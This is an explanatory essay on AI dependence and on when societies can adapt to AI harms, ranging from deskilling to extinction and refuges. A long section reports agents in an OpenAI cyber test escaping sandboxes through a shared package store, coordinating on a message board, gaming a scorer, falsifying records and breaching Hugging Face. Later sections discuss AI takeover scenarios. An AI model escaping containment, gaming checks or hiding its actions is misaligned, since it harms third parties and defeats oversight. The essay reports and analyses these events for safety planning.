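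People who have not yet learned a skill face a different risk from those who already have it, because relying on AI may keep them from learning it. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot raised scores in maths practice by 48 per cent. In a later exam without it, those students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the loss, so the effect on learning depends partly on how the tool is designed.

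Trained doctors, then, can probably regain their unaided skill through practice, but a generation that never acquired it would take much longer. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to detect adenomas adequately, and these trainees would also need someone to teach them.

### Cyber defence, AI checkers and public offices

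AI that watches a network and blocks intruders can create a levee effect. Managers who trust it may connect more equipment to the network and put off replacing old systems, so an intruder who gets through can do more damage. Engineers may gradually lose their detailed knowledge of the network. They also give up some authority to the AI, because a person can't approve each response to an attack that spreads in seconds.

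Such a defence can fail without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's ordinary security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but most were working again within about ten days because the repair was simple and enough people knew how to do it. Offline backups and separated networks still help when the security software itself causes the problem.

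When AI systems check other AI systems, the main loss is an independent opinion. Suppose one system makes ten serious mistakes in every 1,000 tasks and a second catches 90 per cent of them, so one gets through. But if the second system can't detect half of the mistakes because it learned from similar data, those five get through along with a tenth of the other five, or 5.5 on average. Adding another checker with the same blind spots only lowers the number to about five.

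Different language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in 2025. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Most of the questions were exam-style, so the rate may differ for other kinds of checking.

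People can restore an independent check if they still review some of the work themselves. Reading a random sample would show how often the checker is wrong and keep reviewers in practice. Restoring this check becomes harder once the AI does work that no available person understands, or so much work that the organisation lacks the staff to review a useful sample. The organisation could then bring back human checking only by slowing the AI down or giving it simpler work.

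Mistakes in public administration tend to fall on the people least able to cope with them. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but an AI version could fail in the same way. The government took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records, assumed they had earned it evenly through the year, and demanded money back if the result did not match what they had reported. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, but under the scheme recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had raised such debts against more than 400,000 people.

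Officials had lost the habit of examining each case, and recipients had trouble finding anyone with the authority to stop a wrong demand. A government can restore a right of appeal by changing the rules, but appeals are of little use without staff who can work out what a person is owed. If an agency dismisses those staff and rewrites its procedures around the software, it may need years to recruit and train replacements. It would need less time if officials elsewhere still handled some cases by hand. If people lost this kind of authority across many institutions at once, recovery would be much harder.

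### When dependence is worth it

Losing an old skill is often no reason to avoid a new technology. City dwellers depend on electricity for water, heating and food, and few of them would be safer if they practised living without it. The same may be true of AI in a clinic. Suppose it raises detection by g percentage points when it is available, and doctors who have come to rely on it detect l points less than before when it is not. If it is unavailable for a share q of examinations, the clinic gains on average as long as

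(1 − q)·g > q·l, or q < g/(g + l)

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found a gain of 8.1 percentage points from AI assistance. If the Polish fall of 6.0 points is the true loss, the AI would be worth having unless it were unavailable for more than 57 per cent of examinations. If the gain were half as large, the limit would still be about 40 per cent. A clinic whose AI fails on two days a year should therefore accept the dependence, unless the assisted rate is no better than doctors' original rate, as the Polish figures give some reason to suspect.

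Airlines have made a similar trade-off with autopilots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound even when they rarely practised it, but without the automation many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising a failed instrument. The year before, the US aviation regulator had urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Regular practice of this kind lowers l and costs much less than giving up the autopilot.

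The formula treats each failure as separate and the loss as fixed, and a dependence becomes more dangerous when either assumption is wrong. If one clinic's AI fails, the clinic can send urgent patients elsewhere. If every clinic in the country uses the same system, they may all lose it on the same day, and the loss, l, is then much larger than any single clinic could have measured. Having few suppliers makes such failures more likely. It also lets a supplier raise its price or withdraw the product once customers can no longer leave.

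Having no manual fallback raises l further. A doctor who detects somewhat fewer adenomas without AI is still useful, but a benefits office without caseworkers may pay nobody until the software is running again.

An organisation can find out how dependent it is by switching the AI off on chosen days and measuring the results, much as the Polish clinics did for their trial. Such drills also keep people in practice. If results without the AI keep getting worse, or nobody is willing to hold the drill, the organisation has good reason to rebuild its fallback before using the AI for more work.

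Drills are much less informative about a system that could act against its users, whether because an attacker has taken it over or because it pursues aims of its own. In that case q is no longer the chance of an accident, because the system may work well for years and fail when failure does the most damage. A long record of good service is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a water pump. The system may also interfere with the fallback, so before people hand it the work, they need backups, staff and shutdown controls that it cannot reach.

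## Which AI harms allow a society to adapt after they appear?

A government that plans to deal with AI harms as they appear is adapting reactively, like a port city that raises its wall only after a flood. Six questions help to show when this is a reasonable gamble:

1. Do people notice the harm?
2. Can they trace it to a cause they can act on?
3. Does society survive the first case?
4. Can anyone undo the damage or compensate for it?
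5. Can the response outpace the spread?
6. Do the people who must respond keep the power to do so?

One "no" can be enough to defeat adaptation, because the steps depend on each other. Regulators cannot act on a cause nobody has found, and a good law achieves little if the people it restrains can ignore it. If a society needs a "yes" to every question, its overall chance is no better than its chance on the hardest one. Even a 90 per cent chance on each, if the chances are independent, gives only

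0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Irreversible damage is a partial exception. Societies learned from deaths in car crashes and made driving safer, even though they couldn't bring back the people who died. A "no" to the fourth question therefore means there will be residual damage, and rules out waiting only when that damage is too great to accept even once.

Preparation can help a society adapt to some harms after they appear. Incident reporting helps people notice a harm, and good records help them trace it. Backups help a hospital get through the first case, insurance pays for losses, and stockpiles speed up the response. But a society has to act in advance to protect its survival and its ability to respond, because it may not get another chance to prepare if it loses either.

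### Applying the questions

The answers below are judgements about a rich country with its present institutions, and several are open to dispute.

| Harm | Noticed? | Traced? | First case survivable? | Undone or compensated? | Response faster than spread? | Responders keep power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Usually | Often far enough | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Intimate deepfakes | Often late | Sometimes | Yes, for society | Only in part | Rarely | Yes |
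| Job loss | Late | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Uncertain | Probably |
| Local power cut | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| National power cut lasting months | Yes | Perhaps | Not for many people | No | No | Doubtful |
| Engineered pandemic | After some spread | Partly | Depends on severity | No | Only with preparation | Depends on severity |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Perhaps too late | Yes | Yes | Only if the rulers fall | Doubtful | No |
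| Gradual disempowerment | Late, if at all | Disputed | Yes, at first | Less and less | Doubtful | Less and less |
| AI takeover | Perhaps too late | Perhaps | Perhaps not | Probably not | No | No |

Fraud is the most favourable case because it has to be traced only as far back as a point where somebody can intervene, such as a bank payment. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Victims often cannot tell whether criminals used AI, but a bank can delay an unusual payment without knowing. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000.

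A society can survive thousands of cases of intimate deepfakes while it improves its laws, but a court cannot make a victim's classmates forget a picture. Removing a reported image also takes far longer than making another.

Job loss is harder to trace to AI, since economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring of young workers it has caused. Money can repair part of the harm. Bernardi and colleagues note that people who lost their jobs to AI could in principle receive more than they used to earn. Such payments would not replace the experience a first job provides, and workers would need to keep enough political influence to get them.

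### A power cut of six hours and one of six months

Whether a society can adapt after an attack on infrastructure depends on the scale of the attack. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, operated the equipment by hand and restored power within about six hours. The country could then study the attack and improve its defences.

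How long a blackout lasts matters more than how large an area it covers. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in an outage that investigators did not attribute to a cyberattack. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning, partly because Spain could draw power from France and Morocco to restart its grid. An attack that also disabled the neighbouring grids would remove that help, and one that destroyed large transformers could make a restart impossible.

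Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for four days. A two-day power cut is expensive but manageable. A ten-day cut may do far more than five times as much harm, because the generators stop on the fifth day unless someone delivers fuel. After some months without power, the engineers who would repair the grid might lack fuel, telephones and food. By then the country would be failing on survival, speed and the ability to respond, even though the attackers had used the same kind of software flaw as in a local attack.

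Spare transformers and manual controls can move a country back towards the milder case by shortening a national disaster enough that people can learn from it.

A society may likewise be able to adapt to some engineered pandemics after they begin, but not to others. Vaccine makers didn't need to know where Covid-19 came from, which scientists still dispute. They needed only the virus's genome. Most institutions kept working through the pandemic, so governments had the chance to learn from it. A much deadlier virus, or several released at once, could kill or frighten away the nurses, drivers and power workers that any response relies on, so masks and air-cleaning systems would have to be in place before the outbreak.

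### When the people who must respond lose power

A society might be unable to adapt to an AI-assisted seizure of power even if everyone knew who had taken control and how. The damage would be permanent if the courts, voters and soldiers who could have reversed it no longer had the means to do so.

Events in South Korea show why it matters that soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got in and voted the order down within about three hours, and Yoon lifted it soon afterwards. Some soldiers were reluctant to carry out their orders. A leader who commanded armed AI systems, or who could run ministries without officials, would need less cooperation from people who might refuse. Laws against such uses of AI work only if governments adopt them while somebody can still enforce them.

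Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify because it may have no recognisable first case. Each transfer of a decision to AI can look like an improvement, even as people become less able to reverse it. A successful AI takeover would, by definition, remove the control people need to adapt, and it could end in human extinction.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured whether the agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to keep them in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments without open internet access, but they could reach a shared store of software packages. They used it to pass messages and then found flaws in it that let them escape the sandboxes.

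The main events come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the store, and an OpenAI team notices disallowed access around this time |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents in an ExploitGym test but advise that it need not stop |
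| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the store and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts containment |
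| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The attack had begun ten days earlier, and the first note in the package store was ten weeks old.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer.

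Hugging Face noticed and limited the harm before anyone had found its source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing which model was behind the attack. That was enough to protect Hugging Face, but agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained control of one of its cloud clusters. To stop them at the source, OpenAI had to recognise that they were its own.

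OpenAI attributed the attack by comparing evidence with the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. Attribution would have been much harder if criminals had been running an open-weight model on rented machines, because no developer would have had matching records or a reason to cooperate.

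The damage was small for an intrusion this deep. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern the tests, according to the account reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but nobody could be sure of deleting all the copied data.

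The defenders were not clearly faster than the attack. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but activity had already fallen sharply. Many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why those runs ended. Hugging Face might have faced a stronger attack if those agents had kept running.

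Hugging Face's ability to respond also depended on having a choice of AI models. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack. Open-weight models also help attackers, but this one let Hugging Face respond without a supplier's permission.

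### What changed, and what a contained failure can teach

OpenAI's main changes count as mitigation because they act on its models and their containment. It is restricting internet access from its research systems and running high-risk code in more strongly isolated environments. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face adapted by fixing the flaws and arranging for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

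These are useful lessons from a small failure. People contained this system, but that doesn't mean they could contain a much more capable one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that developers could contain such a system. They then learn that developers contained a weaker one. If this outcome had a 95 per cent chance in the world where the stronger system is containable, and a 90 per cent chance in the world where it is not, their estimate should rise only to

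0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The numbers are invented, but an outcome is weak evidence whenever it was likely in both scenarios, as seems to have been the case in July 2026. When agents tampered with records of their actions, the reasons they wrote down were about the scorer, never about human investigators. METR found falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These were obvious small tests, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones. A system that wanted to avoid people's attention would have had little reason to leave such a large message board behind.

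The incident does not show that a more capable system would escape, either. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, on a research model trained to be unusually persistent. METR was not asked to determine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. It also could not run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

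Those gaps limit what anyone can learn. Airlines learn from crashes partly because similar aircraft keep flying, so a repair to one design prevents many later accidents. AI developers may replace a model within months, and a repair to one model helps the next only if both share the cause it addresses. METR therefore wants independent investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Developers may also penalise only the misconduct they detect, which could teach models to avoid detection.

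### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), written well before modern AI, David Collingridge argued that people cannot foresee a technology's effects well until it is in wide use, and that by then it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. While a technology is new, its form is still changing and its effects have not yet appeared. The effects become clear as people build the technology into products, businesses and habits, which also makes it harder to remove.

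Of the six questions, those about noticing and tracing a harm cover whether a society can learn what went wrong, and those about speed and the power to respond cover whether it can act on that knowledge. A city that bans a new kind of scooter after a year of accidents has probably acted in time. But a benefits office that discovers a fault in its AI after dismissing its caseworkers can't quickly switch back.

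Collingridge recommended that governments favour decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse easily, rather than wait for certainty or forbid whatever they do not understand. For AI, this favours releasing a model through paid access before publishing its weights, and keeping human staff during a trial of automated administration. It may also justify some delay in publishing weights even when the evidence of danger is weak, because a company that waits can still publish them later, whereas it cannot recall them after publication.

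Advanced AI could make the dilemma worse because, unlike a road or a power station, a system that pursued its own aims might resist removal.

### One blow or many

A society that survives many separate harms can also collapse later. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a large, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes human extinction or irreversible decline. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another event triggers an irreversible collapse.

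Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040, in which nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through networks of household devices, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they make one another worse. People who distrust official messages, for instance, are less likely to follow instructions in a blackout.

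A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any increase in the size of the shocks. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of capacity to respond and needs at least 50 to handle a shock. Each shock uses up 10 points, and the society rebuilds 6 before the next. After n shocks and recoveries it has

100 − 4n

points. When the fourteenth shock arrives it has only 48, so a shock no larger than the first overwhelms it. If it could rebuild all 10 points each time, it would never reach that stage. Coral reefs face the same problem when heatwaves return before they have recovered.

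Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen without showing that one is likely. Shocks can also strengthen a society, as when a bank improves its checks after a fraud. The main question is whether people usually come out of each disruption better or worse prepared for the next. Planners therefore need to apply the six questions to combinations of harms as well as to each harm separately. Ordinary work on fraud or public trust also matters for catastrophic risk, because it preserves the capacity to respond.

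A decisive catastrophe, by contrast, may come without earlier failures of the same kind to learn from. In that case, a long record of responding well to fraud would provide little reassurance.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Answering "yes" to all six questions shows only that a society could adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, doubts that it would. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a forum post about Buterin's case for defensive technology, he challenges the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI if AI improves gradually. He asks where he can find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand.

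"AI-induced psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. The harm was gradual, visible and well within society's power to address, yet the defence Yudkowsky describes was not ready when people needed it. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to handle such conversations better, and estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But this training was a change to the AI, made after people had been harmed, so it does not support the hope that defences will be ready before the harm occurs.

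Yudkowsky also argues that a disaster may not be enough to make governments act. He writes that after Covid-19 they did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, or invest massively in fast defences. The US government did pause federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack support his pessimism. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. The staff who investigated in early July removed some of the agents' access, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed two days after staff found that agents controlled the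 package store.

OpenAI responded much more forcefully once it had linked its agents to a publicly known attack on another company. Within five days it had stopped all use of the main model. A named victim and public attention may therefore prompt action more effectively than an internal alert. Governments could create some of that pressure earlier by requiring developers to report serious near misses to an outside body that can halt a test. Otherwise, developers may keep treating warnings as routine until somebody outside the company has been harmed.

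## Why might extinction by AI leave nothing to adapt with?

Dealing with AI harms as they appear requires that somebody is left to deal with them. The argument that extinction rules this out has three steps:

1. To adapt after an event, a society needs survivors who can act.
2. Human extinction leaves no survivors.
3. So nobody can adapt to extinction afterwards, and only what people do beforehand can help.

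In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates endurable disasters, which people can recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which destroy their victims or cripple them for good. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable for humanity as a whole. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a terminal disaster. People learned to cope with epidemics and car accidents through trial and error, but with existential risks, Bostrom writes, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He therefore calls it unworkable to wait and see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience.

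Humanity's survival so far does little to weaken the argument. Anyone looking back on human history would belong to a species that had survived, even if most intelligent species died out early. Bostrom therefore warns against inferring from our survival that humanity is hard to kill.

People can still learn from smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, but only as far as those failures resemble the fatal one.

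### Attack and extinction

The three steps concern what happens after extinction, so they don't prove some people's stronger claim that no preparation could stop an attack by a hostile AI from killing everyone. The attack would come before extinction, and people might have hours or years to isolate themselves, disconnect machines or fight back.

Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people. In a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. They judged that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, but they could not rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. An AI trying to cause extinction would then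 have to find the survivors or stop them from recovering.

Preparing for such an attack can count as adaptation. A stocked shelter might save its occupants even if nobody had changed the AI or delayed its release. The argument therefore rules out reactive adaptation to extinction but not proactive adaptation. The shelter would count as prevention in the earlier model of spending on a disaster with a damage floor, because it lowers the chance of extinction.

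### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) groups preparations by the stage at which they could stop a disaster. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. This sense of resilience is narrower than the one used for AI policy in general.

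For a hostile AI, prevention includes not building it, or making it trustworthy first. Response includes cutting off the computers it runs on and protecting people from its first attacks. Resilience depends on food stocks, isolated communities and the ability to rebuild.

The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

p = c · g · e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. If these are 10, 50 and 20 per cent, p is 1 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves p, so a planner should look for the one that is cheapest to halve. The first improvements to each layer are usually the cheapest, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should normally cover all three. They make an exception for a layer that can achieve almost nothing. Once a large asteroid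 has hit the Earth, for example, it is unclear that anyone could keep the damage from becoming global.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the last stage of this scenario an agency risk, meaning that an attacker is deliberately trying to reach everyone. The attacker can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them.

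An attacker that can defeat one layer can therefore probably defeat the next. Suppose that nine in ten of the hostile AIs that could start a catastrophe are limited and the tenth is overwhelming. A limited AI has a 20 per cent chance of making the catastrophe global and then a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, while an overwhelming one always does both. The chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is

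(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 1 × 1) = 0.118

If shelters halved a limited AI's chance of killing all the survivors, the overall chance of extinction would fall only from 11.8 to 10.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in any case like this, most of the danger comes from systems that shelters can't protect against. It would be more useful to make such systems less likely to exist, or to find defences that work even against them.

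### Refuges

The philosopher Karim Jebari, in *Existential Risks* (2015), proposes underground refuges for extinction threats that nobody has foreseen. He borrows from safety engineering, in which designers add barriers without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The refuges would be isolated, self-sufficient and continuously staffed, so people would already be inside if a disaster came without warning. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) consider how such refuges could keep a small population alive, and favour designs that need nothing from the Earth's surface.

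Beckstead (2015) is more doubtful about refuges in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* Existing shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples already serve partly as refuges. In many catastrophes, a refuge would make little difference, either because many people would survive without it or because the damage would be too great for it to help. In a food crisis or a social collapse, refuges would add little to the world's stock of people, food and skills. Beckstead thinks their most promising contribution would be isolation and coordination. Their cost per life saved would be unimpressive, so the case for building them depends largely on how much weight people give to future generations.

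Islands already offer some isolation at far lower cost. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* treats surviving a disaster as a "plan B" alongside preventing it. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept infected ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa allowed passengers from an infected ship ashore, and more than a fifth of its population died.

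Islands might also help in a dark winter, when soot from a nuclear war or dust from an asteroid impact blocks sunlight and crops fail. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that Australia, New Zealand and a few other island countries could probably still feed their people. They would also need fuel and spare parts, much of which they import.

A hostile AI could search for survivors, unlike a virus or a dust cloud. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them. Drones kill the few who remain, including people in bunkers and on submarines. This ending is imagined and isn't evidence that an AI could do it, but it shows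 why a refuge would protect people less against an opponent that knows where it is.

A secret refuge might last longer. But a commenter on Kokotajlo's forum post about Buterin's reply to the scenario points out that people in hiding would be no threat to the AI, and would reveal themselves as soon as they tried to do anything. They might survive but be unable to rebuild. Hiding would help most if the AI broke down, or if it wanted people out of its way but did not care about the last few thousand. In the second case, its factories might eventually ruin the environment the survivors depended on.

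### Could defences make an attack fail?

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* disputes that this victory would be so easy. He accepts the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He mainly objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in buildings. Sensors that continuously read the genetic material in the environment would make it hard for a slow-acting virus to reach everyone unnoticed.

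Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, which means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. But he thinks defences may not need to defeat an attack to prevent one, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

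How well this deterrent works depends on what the AI has to lose. Let K be the value to the AI of keeping its present position and W the value of winning, and suppose that it gets nothing if the attack fails. It gains on average from attacking only if its chance of success, s, satisfies

s > K / W

If an AI's present position is worth 90 per cent as much to it as winning, it needs a better than 90 per cent chance of winning to justify an attack. If it expects people to shut it down or change its goals soon, its present position may be worth only a tenth as much as winning, and an 11 per cent chance is enough. An AI with a secure position could also wait for better odds. The delay would help people only if their defences improved faster than the AI's means of attack.

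Buterin sets three conditions for defences to work on a large scale. The forces that protect people physically must not all answer to the hostile AI. The AI must not be able to disable every country's or city's digital defences at once. It also must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To help with the last condition, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. Getting everyone to use it within a few years would be difficult, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and people in important company roles.

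Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread enough to maintain a balance of power, and he thinks this danger makes blanket opposition to open-weight models riskier. Spreading capabilities would also give society less time to prepare for misuse by criminals, so a government worried about both dangers would face a difficult trade-off. Buterin does not conclude that developers should go faster.

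### Who would build the defences?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objects that in this scenario the defensive technology would come from AI. The best systems all belong to one coalition, so they could fail to build any defence that threatened their plans, or build it badly. More AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems on similar data with similar methods. Demski also doubts that rebutting particular methods of attack is useful, since a superintelligent AI would probably find a better one than people can.

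Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to the idea of loyal personal AI. In the scenario's bad ending, nobody works out in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. Even if a rival company had a trustworthy AI, he thinks a six-month lag would probably be too much, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the weaker one had missed or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

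He also argues that resisting the first attack would not be enough. France might protect its power grid and networks against a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. He accepts, though, that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a sudden massacre.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover, replies that a six-month lag may not matter much, because broad physical infrastructure takes years to build and so does an AI takeover. Suppose a hostile AI needs 36 months to build the factories and drones for an attack. Defenders who start six months later and need 24 months to install their protections finish in month 30, before the attack. If the AI needs only 12 months, the defenders are a quarter of the way through when it attacks. The importance of the lag depends on how long each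 side takes to build, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for a superintelligent AI. *AI 2027* itself leaves more than two years between the arrival of superhuman AI and the attack.

Davidson's reply does not help if the hostile AI is also in charge of building the defences. He suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo doubts that this evidence would persuade enough people. He compares it to outsiders listing ways to limit OpenAI's power. He thinks OpenAI would be pursuing few of them, but people could not agree that this proved bad faith. He accepted a point from another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, that things would be different if the whole company distrusted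 its AI, but in the scenario its leaders trust it.

Having several powerful AIs would not necessarily keep people safe either. Finnveden thinks that if all of them were misaligned, they might overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. Davidson answers that any one of them could side with people against the others in return for a deal backed by law. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks people could not enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to honour it. Finnveden supports trying to make deals, but he doubts that people would offer a large enough share of future resources to satisfy an AI that wanted a lot of them.

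Buterin and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether anyone else will still have trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable when a hostile AI becomes able to attack. Better evidence about air filters would do little to settle this, because Kokotajlo already agrees that a friendly rival could foil any particular attack with careful preparation. Buterin agrees that defence fails against an actor with a very large lead, and both think slower progress would leave more room for defence.

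Evidence about today's AI is mixed. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, which suggests rivals can stay fairly close, but this may change if AI speeds up its own development. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which gives Demski's worry some support, although giving the same wrong answers on an exam is very different from sharing a wish to seize power.

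Some defences do not depend on advanced AI. People can install air filters, stockpile masks and fit manual controls to power stations now, before they have to rely on AI systems they may not be able to trust. This avoids Demski's objection about who builds the defences, though a hostile AI would know about the equipment and could plan around it.

### Last resorts against a rogue AI

Governments might also try to destroy a rogue AI after it had spread to computers around the world. In a separate 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer assessed three options. Governments could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. They could try to shut down the internet worldwide. Or they could release specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue AI or take over the computing power it needs.

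He found no option that governments could count on. The pulse would also damage the power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and it has no single off switch. An AI built to fight another AI could also escape control. These measures would be very late mitigation, since they act on the AI and its reach. Their side effects could also be catastrophic.

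Any of the three would also require governments to recognise the danger in time. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had records of what they had done. A government would need much stronger evidence before it disabled its own power grid, and other governments would have to agree quickly for a global shutdown to work. Officials can prepare by deciding beforehand who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. They can also make the smaller steps more practical, for example by ensuring that operators of large data centres can cut the power by hand.

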